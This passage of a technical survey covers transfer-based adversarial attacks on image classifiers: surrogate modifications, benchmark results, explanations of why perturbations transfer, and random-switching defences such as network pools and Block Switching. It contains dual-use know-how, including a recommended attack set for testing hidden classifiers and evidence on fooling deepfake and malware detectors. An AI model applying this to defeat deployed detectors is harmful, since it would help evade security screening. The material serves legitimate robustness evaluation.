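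Feature-level attacks had mixed results in the benchmark. FIA averaged 38.6% and a related method, ILA, 37.7%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Methods that choose the weights differently do much better. BFA, which separates features specific to the surrogate from those likely to transfer, fooled VGG-16 on 94.1% of images and ViT on 52.7%. A feature-level attack is not always a stronger test than MI-FGSM, so the tester should check which feature-level attack a paper used.

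### Changing the surrogate: skip gradients and ghost networks

An attacker controls the surrogate completely and can alter it to produce more transferable gradients. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 consist of blocks that add a computed change F to their input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)$$

The direct route for x_l is called a skip connection. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) leaves the network's predictions unchanged but multiplies the gradient through F by a factor γ below 1. The gradient along a route through three computed changes is therefore multiplied by γ³, or one eighth when γ = 0.5, while the route through the skip connections keeps its full strength. According to the paper, skip connections expose low-level information that transfers better across networks. In the benchmark, this method fooled VGG-16 on 73.2% of images, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM.

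Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, make random changes to the surrogate instead. They call each altered version a ghost network because the attacker never trains or stores it. For residual networks, they multiply each skip connection by a random number close to 1:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l, W_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda, 1+\Lambda]$$

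For other networks, they apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, before every layer:

$$x_{l+1} = f_l\left(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda)$$

Each entry of r_l is 1 with probability 1 − Λ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average input to the layer the same. Li and colleagues chose Λ so that the surrogate's accuracy fell by about 10%. This gave Λ = 0.22 for the skip connections of ResNet-50 but 0.006 for dropout in Inception v3, since small errors build up over many layers.

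The attacker draws a new ghost network at every step, so ten steps use ten different networks at roughly the cost of attacking one. Averaging several ghost networks within each step costs more but transfers better. With ResNet-50 as the base and a budget of 8/255, the average transfer rates to eight other networks were:

| Network used to compute each step | Relative cost | Plain iteration | With momentum |
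|---|---|---|---|
| The original ResNet-50 | 1 | 16.3% | 29.4% |
| One ghost network, the same at every step | 1 | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| One new ghost network per step | 1 | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Ten ghost networks, the same at every step | 10 | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| Ten new ghost networks per step | 10 | 35.9% | 50.6% |

A single fixed ghost network is a worse surrogate than the original network, so the benefit comes from using a variety of them. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) suggests that both kinds of random change weaken the interactions among perturbed pixels, so the attack relies less on particular combinations of pixel changes.

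*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested a separate reimplementation of ghost networks in targeted attacks. Adding ghost networks to an attack that already used momentum, resizing and shifting raised the success rate from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception v3.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ghost networks do worse than other multi-surrogate attacks, but their comparison may be unfair. They list ghost networks among the attacks that use four surrogates, including VGG-16. The other attacks in that group fool VGG-16 on at least 95% of images, but ghost networks do so on only 77.4%, which suggests that the ghost network attack used ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. If so, it should be compared with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, which it outperformed against both VGG-16 (77.4% versus 57.9%) and ViT (18.2% versus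 14.5%).

Some defences randomly drop values or skip layers in the hidden model, much as ghost networks do in the surrogate. An attacker who already varies the surrogate this way has an advantage against those defences.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested most of them under common settings. Each untargeted attack took ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255. The test set was 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, and ResNet-50 was the default surrogate. The other models were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3), four transformers or hybrids (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences included an adversarially trained network and DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification.

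The published averages include results on the surrogate models. This inflates every attack's average, especially for multi-surrogate attacks, which use four of the thirteen models as surrogates. The table below averages the published rates over only the four transformers and five defences, leaving out all four convolutional networks. It lists the attack with the highest published average in each family, with two simpler attacks for comparison.

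| Family | Attack | ViT | DiffPure | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | I-FGSM | 7.5% | 8.7% | 19.1% |
| Momentum | MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Improved gradients | MEF | 68.4% | 44.3% | 69.7% |
| Transformed images | OPS | 90.6% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| Intermediate features | BFA | 52.7% | 26.0% | 61.7% |
| Trained perturbation generator | LTP | 53.5% | 26.0% | 64.4% |
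| Altered surrogate | DRA | 75.3% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Several surrogates | MBA | 53.7% | 24.8% | 63.0% |

OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, leads by a wide margin. DRA comes second and fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely. The ranking of families is less certain than the gaps make it look. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing families directly, since an attacker can combine them. They also gave every attack ten steps but did not equalise the number of gradients per step. When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of copies at 21, their own method did best in more cases than OPS did.

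The review found several unfair comparisons in earlier papers. Some newer gradient methods had never been compared with the strongest older one. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, for example, average 36.3% and 39.9% in the benchmark, close to plain MI-FGSM and well below the earlier VMI-FGSM at 52.7%. Several papers on image transformations used gradient-based attacks as baselines, although transformation attacks usually do better. Rankings also change on defended models. TIM is barely better than MI-FGSM on average, but it fools DiffPure on 32.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM.

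Wang and colleagues also recommend saving perturbed images as PNG or JPG before testing them, because many studies evaluate the images as floating-point numbers, whereas an attacker usually has to submit a file with whole-number pixel values. They also say studies should state which pretrained weights they used, because recent versions of the standard ResNet weights are harder to fool.

In the benchmark, nearly every untargeted attack, strong or weak, succeeded on 38% to 51% of images against the adversarially trained network. This is probably because the network already misclassifies more than a third of the unaltered images and the success rate counts those errors. Targeted attacks, which such errors rarely help, mostly succeeded on 0.2% of images or fewer. Dong and colleagues avoided counting such errors by using only images that every model classified correctly.

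Targeted transfer is generally much harder, even with the 300 steps the benchmark allows. The SU attack reached its target label on every image for ResNet-50 but on only 6.2% for VGG-16. The best result came from L2T, which learns a combination of transformations during the attack. It reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, although it was designed for untargeted attacks.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

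Awad and colleagues asked whether adversarial training also makes a network a better surrogate. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same networks. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as hidden models, each in both versions. The attack was MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels, with a budget of 16/255. The figures below are the hidden models' average accuracy on the perturbed images, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer:

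| Surrogate | Hidden model with adversarial training | Hidden model with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary training | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of hidden model, by 35 percentage points against adversarially trained models but only 6 against ordinary ones. As in the CIFAR-10 test by Mądry and colleagues, the choice of surrogate changes how safe a defended classifier looks. With ordinary surrogates alone, the adversarially trained models look safer than undefended ones (48.1% against 32.9%), but they look considerably less safe when the surrogates are also adversarially trained.

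Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the features that adversarial training favours. They examined which pixels influenced the predictions for a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Perturbing the main parts of an object should affect any network that recognises it by those parts. The evidence is suggestive but consists of a few example images.

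The effect that Awad and colleagues found may be weaker for surrogates trained with larger perturbation budgets. They trained the networks against perturbations of 2/255 and attacked them with a budget eight times as large, so the hidden models faced much larger perturbations than they had been trained to resist. The result is compatible with the earlier ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, which showed no consistent link between robustness and transfer, because that study compared defended models with one another, whereas Awad and colleagues compared defended models with undefended ones.

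### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Attacks usually transfer more easily within an architecture family. Awad and colleagues found that the hidden model's accuracy under attack was lowest, at 9.0%, when both it and the surrogate were convolutional and adversarially trained. With two adversarially trained transformers, accuracy was 12.0%. Attacks transferred well between closely related models such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201 even after ordinary training.

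Attacks seem to transfer better from a transformer to a convolutional network than in the other direction. In the benchmark, most attacks designed for transformers and computed on ViT fooled ResNet-50 on roughly 40% to 60% of images and VGG-16 on 66% to 84%. Among attacks computed on ResNet-50, MI-FGSM fooled ViT on 14.5% of images and the skip-connection method on 18.9%. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues did not publish results for the same basic attack in both directions, and VGG-16 is easy to fool from any surrogate.

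Stronger attacks have narrowed the gap between convolutional and transformer targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%. A low transfer rate from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer can therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a real difference between the networks. Liu and colleagues' method transferred better to several hidden models from ResNet-18 than from the much deeper ResNet-101, so a larger surrogate is not always better.

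### A strict test without queries

An attacker who tries several perturbations on the hidden model and keeps the best is using queries, even without estimating gradients. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, ruled this out in a study of deepfake detectors, which classify face images as real or fake. Their attack used three convolutional surrogates and did not use the two hidden transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, to compute, tune or choose a perturbation. They ran the hidden detectors only on the final images.

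The test used 713 fake images of lower quality and 693 of higher quality. On the lower-quality set, the results against ViT-B/16 were:

| Attack | Fooled at least one surrogate | Fooled ViT-B/16 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 6.8% | 5.2–8.9% |
| AutoAttack-PGD | 100% | 19.6% | 16.8–22.8% |
| ARMOR++ | 100% | 44.3% | 40.7–48.0% |

All three attacks look perfect on the surrogates, but their success on the hidden detector differs more than sixfold. ARMOR++, which combines several kinds of perturbation, also fooled Swin-B on 40.8% of the images. On the higher-quality images, its success fell to 32.1% and 28.7%. On the lower-quality images, adversarially retraining ViT-B/16 reduced the attack's success from 44.3% to 19.8%, while randomly resizing each input reduced it to 27.6%. The researchers did not adapt the attack to either defence, so these figures probably overstate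 the protection.

The comparison between attacks is slightly uneven. Korgialas and colleagues ran the baselines with a perturbation limit of 8/255, but ARMOR++ could raise its limit to 16/255 when progress stalled. It still reached 37.4% without that increase. It also needed about 13,400 passes through the surrogates per image, against 300 for MI-FGSM. All five detectors started from ImageNet weights and were trained on the same deepfake data, so an attacker without that data might do worse.

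### A minimum set of attacks

A tester who wants to know how a hidden classifier stands up to transfer attacks should run at least these:

1. FGSM and PGD on each surrogate. They are cheap, and PGD should fool an undefended surrogate on nearly every image. If it does not, the attack code probably has a fault.
2. MI-FGSM with μ = 1, which makes the results comparable with most published work.
3. MI-FGSM with a strong image transformation, such as BSR, DeCoWA or OPS, and about 20 copies per step.
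4. The same transformation attack on the averaged logits of several surrogates, including a convolutional network, a transformer and an adversarially trained model.

The adversarially trained surrogate is essential if the hidden model was adversarially trained. If the tester can query the hidden model, the set should also include a surrogate trained on the labels that model returns. Ghost networks are worth adding for residual surrogates because using a new one at each step adds almost no computation. If there is time for another attack, MEF or BFA would test a different approach. Targeted attacks need a separate run with several hundred steps.

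The tester should choose all settings on the surrogates, using one of them as a stand-in for the hidden model, before submitting the saved images. The test set should include only images that the hidden model classifies correctly before they are altered. The report should give each attack's success rate and the share of images that at least one attack fooled. The combined share better shows the classifier's weaknesses, but an attacker with only one submission per image could not match it without knowing in advance which attack would work on each image.

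## Why perturbations transfer, and the argument for changing the network

Switching between networks can stop a transfer attack only if the networks fail on different perturbations. Whether they do depends on why perturbations transfer. Researchers have offered several explanations, which overlap more than they conflict. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that, according to several of them, transfer fails because of some mismatch in the models' internal geometry.

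### Gradient alignment

A classifier's margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier makes a mistake once the margin falls below zero. Suppose an attacker takes a step of Euclidean length ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's margin fastest. If the hidden model is roughly linear over that distance, its own margin falls by

$$\Delta m \approx \varepsilon \cdot \|g\|_2 \cdot \cos\varphi$$

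Here g is the gradient of the hidden model's margin with respect to the image, and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive this formula for binary classifiers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*.

Suppose an attack takes a step of length 0.5 on a target with a gradient norm of 4 and a margin of 1. The margin falls by 0.5 × 4 × cos φ, or 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between the step and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. A white-box attack has a cosine of 1 and lowers the margin by 2, twice the required amount. A transfer attack needs a cosine above 0.5, or an angle below 60 degrees. With a cosine of 0.3, the margin falls by only 0.6 and the attack fails. Doubling the step length halves the required cosine to 0.25.

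Even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with any given gradient, so it would change the margin by only about 0.04.

When the limit applies to each pixel, the signs of the gradients matter instead of the angle between them. In the three-pixel FGSM example, the surrogate's signs were (−, +, −) and the limit was 8 levels. Suppose the gradient of a hidden classifier's margin is (0.06, −0.02, −0.03). The changes to the first two pixels lower its margin, but the change to the third raises it. The margin still falls by 8 × (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.03) = 0.40, which is 45% of the 0.88 achieved by a white-box attack.

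The linear estimate becomes less reliable as the step grows. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the estimate can be wrong by up to βε²/2. With β = 2 in the first example, the error could reach 0.25, so the cosine would have to exceed 0.625 to guarantee success.

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates and hidden models on separate sets of images and used no queries. Better-aligned surrogates produced attacks that came closer to white-box strength, and the correlation was statistically significant. Hidden models with larger gradients were easier to fool, at least among models of the same type. Attacks transferred worse from surrogates whose loss changed a lot when the researchers retrained them on different samples of the data. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates were more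 stable, and their attacks usually transferred better. The main findings held for Android malware too. The neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the tests give little evidence of how strong these effects are in large image classifiers.

Gradient alignment does not always predict which attack transfers best. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) followed four iterated attacks on radar-signal classifiers over 20 steps. VMI-FGSM had the best gradient alignment with the hidden models, but SSTA fooled them more often. A tester can therefore use alignment to choose among surrogates, but still needs to run the attacks.

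### Shared adversarial directions

The formula also implies that many different perturbations can fool the same model. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that if a step needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient, the largest number of mutually perpendicular steps that qualify is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \right\rfloor, d\right)$$

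where d is the number of pixel values. A required cosine of 0.5 allows four such directions, and one of 0.15 allows 44. The more directions a model has, the likelier it is to share some with another model.

They used this result to construct perpendicular perturbations of MNIST digits, then tested them on a second network. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 5. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 5 would change each pixel by about 46 grey levels.

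| Average result | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fooled the hidden model | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fooled the hidden model | 89% | 63% |

The convolutional networks, which are more similar to the classifiers that switching defences protect, shared far fewer directions, but most random mixtures still fooled the hidden model.

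Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two networks' decision boundaries were. In an adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 from the input, and the hidden model's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. Adversarially training the hidden model widened the gap to 0.63, but a perturbation of length 5 could still easily cross both boundaries. The gap also helps explain why DeepFool's minimal perturbations transferred so poorly.

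Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that large adversarial regions also exist in modern image networks. They searched for up to 50 perpendicular adversarial directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The decision boundary generally stayed close in the directions between these as well. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. However, they did not test transfer, and two networks can have similarly shaped boundaries in different places.

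Perturbations do not always transfer between two vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then marked each image with a two-pixel pattern that perfectly predicted the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. Each model remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two perturbations.

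### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why separately trained networks have common weak directions. They argue that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. For two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, they call a feature f useful if

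$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the class after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Training for accuracy favours the use of such features, and two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones.

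To test this, the researchers slightly perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on unperturbed ones. When they chose the new classes at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

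In a stricter version, every class had a fixed replacement, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The new networks must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the relabelled images from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if networks share features. The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work on constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a new network cannot learn to classify well from them.

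The features that networks share depend on how the networks were trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions to which classifiers were most sensitive. Similarity was near zero between ordinary networks but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. Between adversarially trained networks, plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS, the strongest attack in the ImageNet benchmark. Attacks can still transfer between ordinary networks despite the near-zero similarity, as the high success rates of OPS in that benchmark show. Awad and colleagues attribute the strong transfer between closely related ordinary networks to the very similar features these networks learn.

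### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

A defender can prevent transfer to first order by training networks to have perpendicular gradients, because the cosine between the gradients is then zero. But the same perturbation can cross both networks' decision boundaries if the boundaries zigzag closely around each other, even when the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

*TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on transfer that take this into account. For a targeted attack of Euclidean length at most ε, the probability that it succeeds on both models F and G is at most

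$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the target label on an unaltered image. B is the largest gradient norm, β limits how quickly the gradients can change, and S̄ is the largest cosine between the two models' loss gradients for any image and label. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive, so it gives no guarantee for large budgets.

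Suppose the average losses are 0.1 each, ℓ_min is 4, B is 2 and ε is 0.5. With fairly smooth models (β = 1), the bound is 11.4% if S̄ = 1 and 9.8% if S̄ = 0. With β = 6, the bounds are 40% and 25%. In this example, making the models smoother lowers the bound more than making their gradients perpendicular.

The experiments support this. The researchers trained one set of CIFAR-10 networks to have perpendicular gradients and another to be smooth as well. Under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, the first set classified 0.0% of images correctly and the second 50.5%. Doubling the budget reduced the second set's accuracy to 15.1%. GAL, an earlier method that also penalises similar gradients, did not prevent attacks from transferring among networks trained with it.

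Smoothness can also help an attacker. The lower bound in *TRS* implies that attacks transfer more reliably between smooth models if their gradients agree. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler surrogates work better. A defender therefore benefits from smoothness only if the networks' gradients also differ.

### How much separate training changes

Networks trained separately can still share an architecture, pretraining and data. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured the effect of each by training 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then attacked each detector with adversarial examples made on each of the others, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

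The average success rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and 19.5% for an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. AutoAttack's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when the attacker's model had the same architecture as the target. For the other attack, sharing the target's pretraining raised the rate by 21 points, and sharing its training data raised it by 19.

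These averages understate what an attacker with many surrogates might achieve. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if either attack worked from at least one surrogate. They excluded surrogates that had the hidden detector's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. By this measure, 64.5% of images were vulnerable. The figure is an upper limit, because an attacker with only one submission would not know which surrogate to use.

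*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a defender simply retrains a model and keeps the new weights secret. The model was Magika, which Gmail uses to identify the file types of attachments and send them to the right malware scanner. Because the attacker changes a few bytes of a file instead of slightly altering every pixel of an image, the success rates do not apply directly to image classifiers.

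With 10 bytes changed, a white-box attack succeeded about 90% of the time, but an attack computed on one retrained copy succeeded only 35% of the time against another. Computing the attack on several copies together recovered much of the difference, and with enough copies the success rate approached that of the white-box attack.

The researchers then tried to make the hidden model differ more from its public version:

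- Changing the architecture made attacks from a single surrogate less successful, but using several surrogates with varied architectures recovered part of the loss.
- Secretly changing which parts of a file the model reads also reduced transfer. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with different settings could still exceed 90% success.
- Training the public model to have different gradients from the hidden one helped against a single surrogate. It helped much less when the attacker used the same method to train more surrogates.
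- Scrambling the input with one round of AES encryption and a secret key worked best. Even with 512 surrogates, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

Google deployed the encryption method in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues caution that it may not work for tasks with subtler patterns than file types. Image classification could well be one of those tasks.

### The defenders' argument

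The case for runtime randomisation can be set out as four premises:

1. Separately trained networks have different weak spots.
2. The attacker cannot know which path will answer a query.
3. Every path stays accurate on ordinary images.
4. One perturbation must therefore defeat many paths at once.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* observes that random perturbations rarely fool a network, and that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights have different weaknesses. It concludes from this that a successful attack must exploit a weakness common to all variants. That conclusion is too strong, because the attacker only has to fool the variant that classifies the submitted image. A perturbation that fools 60% of equally likely variants will succeed on about 60% of submissions.

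The evidence needed differs for each premise:

| Premise | Supporting evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Different weak spots | Strong attacks on one path rarely fool the others | Strong attacks often transfer between paths |
| Unknown path | The system draws a new, unpredictable path for each query | Attackers can predict the draw, or identify a path from its scores while it remains in use |
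| Accurate paths | Even the worst path has nearly the clean accuracy of an ordinary network | A good average hides some inaccurate paths |
| Many paths at once | Perturbations computed on many paths together still fail on most paths | Such perturbations fool most paths, including ones the attacker did not use |

The evidence that weak spots differ is mixed. The drop from 90% to 35% in the file study shows that retraining alone can change them substantially. But the paths in a switching defence usually share their architecture and training data, and sharing either increased transfer between deepfake detectors. Adversarially training every path could also make their weak spots more alike.

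Keeping the path secret is probably the easiest condition to meet, but it protects little if the paths have similar weaknesses, because an attacker can target those weaknesses without knowing which path the network will use.

Accuracy and diversity can conflict. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training every path to be accurate tends to make them all use the same predictive but fragile features. The experiment with 3s and 7s shows that accurate models can rely on different features, but it depended on an artificial pattern and two different types of model. In the file study, extra rounds of encryption made the classifier significantly less accurate.

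Whether one perturbation can defeat many paths depends largely on how well their gradients align. Return to the example with a budget of 0.5, gradient norms of 4 and margins of 1, and suppose every pair of paths has the same cosine. The attacker can follow one path's gradient or the average over 20 paths. To first order, the margin of a path that the attacker has not used falls by:

| Cosine between any two paths | Using one path | Using the average of 20 paths |
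|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

With a cosine of 0.3, an attack on any single path fails on the others, but an attack on the average of the paths succeeds. A low transfer rate between individual paths is therefore weak evidence that the whole defence is secure. Testing it against attacks that average over many paths gives stronger evidence.

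Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, likewise argue that randomness does not protect a classifier if its paths still have similar gradients. Their proposed bound on transfer is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it would rule out transfer between paths whose gradients are perpendicular. The results in *TRS* suggest that some attacks could still transfer in that case.

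Adding paths can also weaken the attack. If K paths have perpendicular gradients and the attacker knows all of them, the average direction has a cosine of 1/√K with each. In the example, the attack lowers every margin by 1.15 when there are three paths, which is enough to fool them all, but by only 0.45 when there are 20.

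## Switching among trained branches at run time

The simplest way to change a network between queries is to train several complete networks and pick one at random for each query. *MTDeep* (2017) proposed this because an attack that works on only one network succeeds less often if the attacker can't tell which network will be used. It introduced the term "differential immunity" for networks that do not share weaknesses, but left open the problem of training such a set. Later designs switch parts of a network instead of whole ones, so a modest number of stored parts can form many paths.

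### A random draw from a pool of networks

In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) measured how well attacks transfer within such a pool. They trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 networks on the same data, starting each network from different random weights. The networks were small, with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer. The attacker had full access to one network from the pool and used it to compute perturbations. A randomly drawn network then classified the perturbed images.

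The main attack was the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -k\right)$$

Z_i is the score for class i before conversion to probabilities, and c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making it succeed. The confidence setting k is the lead that the target class must have over every other class. With k = 0, scores of 7 for the target and 6.5 for the runner-up are enough, but with k = 10 the attack keeps enlarging the perturbation until the lead reaches 10.

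The attacked network itself classified almost none of the perturbed images correctly at any setting. Networks drawn from the pool of 50 did much better, but less so as the confidence rose:

| Confidence k | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Traffic signs | Mean perturbation length on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84% | 99% | 96% | 0 |
| 0 | 80.7% | 95.2% | 74.0% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 76.3% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 0.51 |
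| 10 | 72.7% | 82.5% | 57.7% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 57.5% | 59.6% | 33.4% | 1.15 |

Even the strongest CIFAR-10 perturbations in the table are fairly small. Their Euclidean length of 1.15, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by about 5/255. The usual budget for this dataset is 8/255, which allows a length of up to 1.74. The protection was therefore already fading well within the usual budget.

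Traffic signs were the weakest case. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the weights of the traffic-sign networks varied less from one training run to the next. They measured the variation by differential entropy, which for normally distributed weights depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the n weights:

$$h(W) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\left[(2\pi e)^n |\Sigma|\right]$$

This is a doubtful measure of how differently two networks behave, because reordering the filters in a layer (and the matching weights in the next) changes many weights without changing any prediction. The size of the perturbations is a simpler explanation. At k = 0, the traffic-sign perturbations had a mean length of 1.38, four times the CIFAR-10 figure, although the images had the same dimensions. Accuracy on traffic signs fell by about 22 percentage points, roughly the same as on CIFAR-10 at k = 20, where the perturbations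 had a similar length.

The figures also leave out part of the risk. Some of the ten-run averages have very large standard deviations. For example, with a pool of 20 on CIFAR-10 at k = 5, accuracy was 70.8% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points. Nine runs at 78.7% and one at zero would give exactly those numbers. Apparently the experiment drew one pair of networks for each run of 1,000 images, and in one run the attacker's network and the answering network were the same. The 33.4% for traffic signs is similarly consistent with two runs at zero and eight at about 42%.

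If a pool draws a new network for every query, the attacker's own network answers a fixed share of queries, which is one in ten for a pool of ten. Zhou and colleagues report 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for such a pool at k = 0, with no sign in any run that the pool drew the attacker's network. If it were drawn for one query in ten, accuracy would fall to about 73%.

A majority vote of the whole pool protected better than drawing one member at random. With 50 networks, the vote classified 89.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at k = 0 and 63.0% at k = 20. But voting takes 50 times the computation, while a random draw needs no more per query than a single network.

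Zhou and colleagues also ran PGD with several budgets. At 0.03, just under 8/255, a pool of ten kept 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence, because the attacked network kept 43.5%, and a well-tuned PGD attack normally brings an undefended network close to zero. According to the paper, the attack averaged gradients over random instances and so did not suit a single fixed network.

An outside attacker would have none of the networks in the pool. Zhou and colleagues argue that training one or more surrogates on the pool's answers would not help, because the defender can always train more networks on similar data. They tested a version of this by jointly attacking ten networks from a pool of 100 and having another random ten vote. The pool resisted at k = 0 but much less at k = 10 and above. From k = 5, a single random network did better than the vote.

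They underestimate an attacker who can also train more networks. Nasr and colleagues nearly matched white-box success against a retrained Gmail file classifier by attacking many retrained copies at once. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection to a design that draws from three to six models known to the attacker. With so few models, an attacker might find one perturbation that misleads them all.

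### Block Switching

A pool of 50 networks takes 50 times the storage of one. In *Block Switching*, Wang and colleagues copy only the lower part of the network and let all the copies share one upper part. The construction has four steps:

1. Train several networks with the same architecture and data from different random starting weights.
2. Cut each network after its first fully connected layer. Keep the lower parts as branches and discard the upper parts.
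3. Connect all the branches to a single new upper part with random weights.
4. Train the assembled network again on the same data while the active branch keeps changing.

The last step is necessary because separately trained branches encode images differently. Output 17 might respond to wheels in one branch and fur in another, and the shared upper part has to learn to handle both. Each training step changes only the active branch and the upper part. Because the branches are already trained, the second round takes only one pass through the data for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. At run time, the network picks one branch at random for each input, so a prediction takes no more computation than before.

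The assembled network was almost as accurate as the five original networks. On CIFAR-10, it reached 78.73%, compared with an average of 78.97% for the originals. On MNIST, it reached 98.95%, compared with 99.02%.

Wang and colleagues then ran targeted white-box attacks on an ordinary network, a network with stochastic activation pruning (SAP, which randomly drops some of the values passed between layers) and the five-branch network. The success rates were:

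| Attack | Ordinary network | SAP | Five branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 | 34.0% | 32.8% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, CW | 100% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with a budget of 0.01 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
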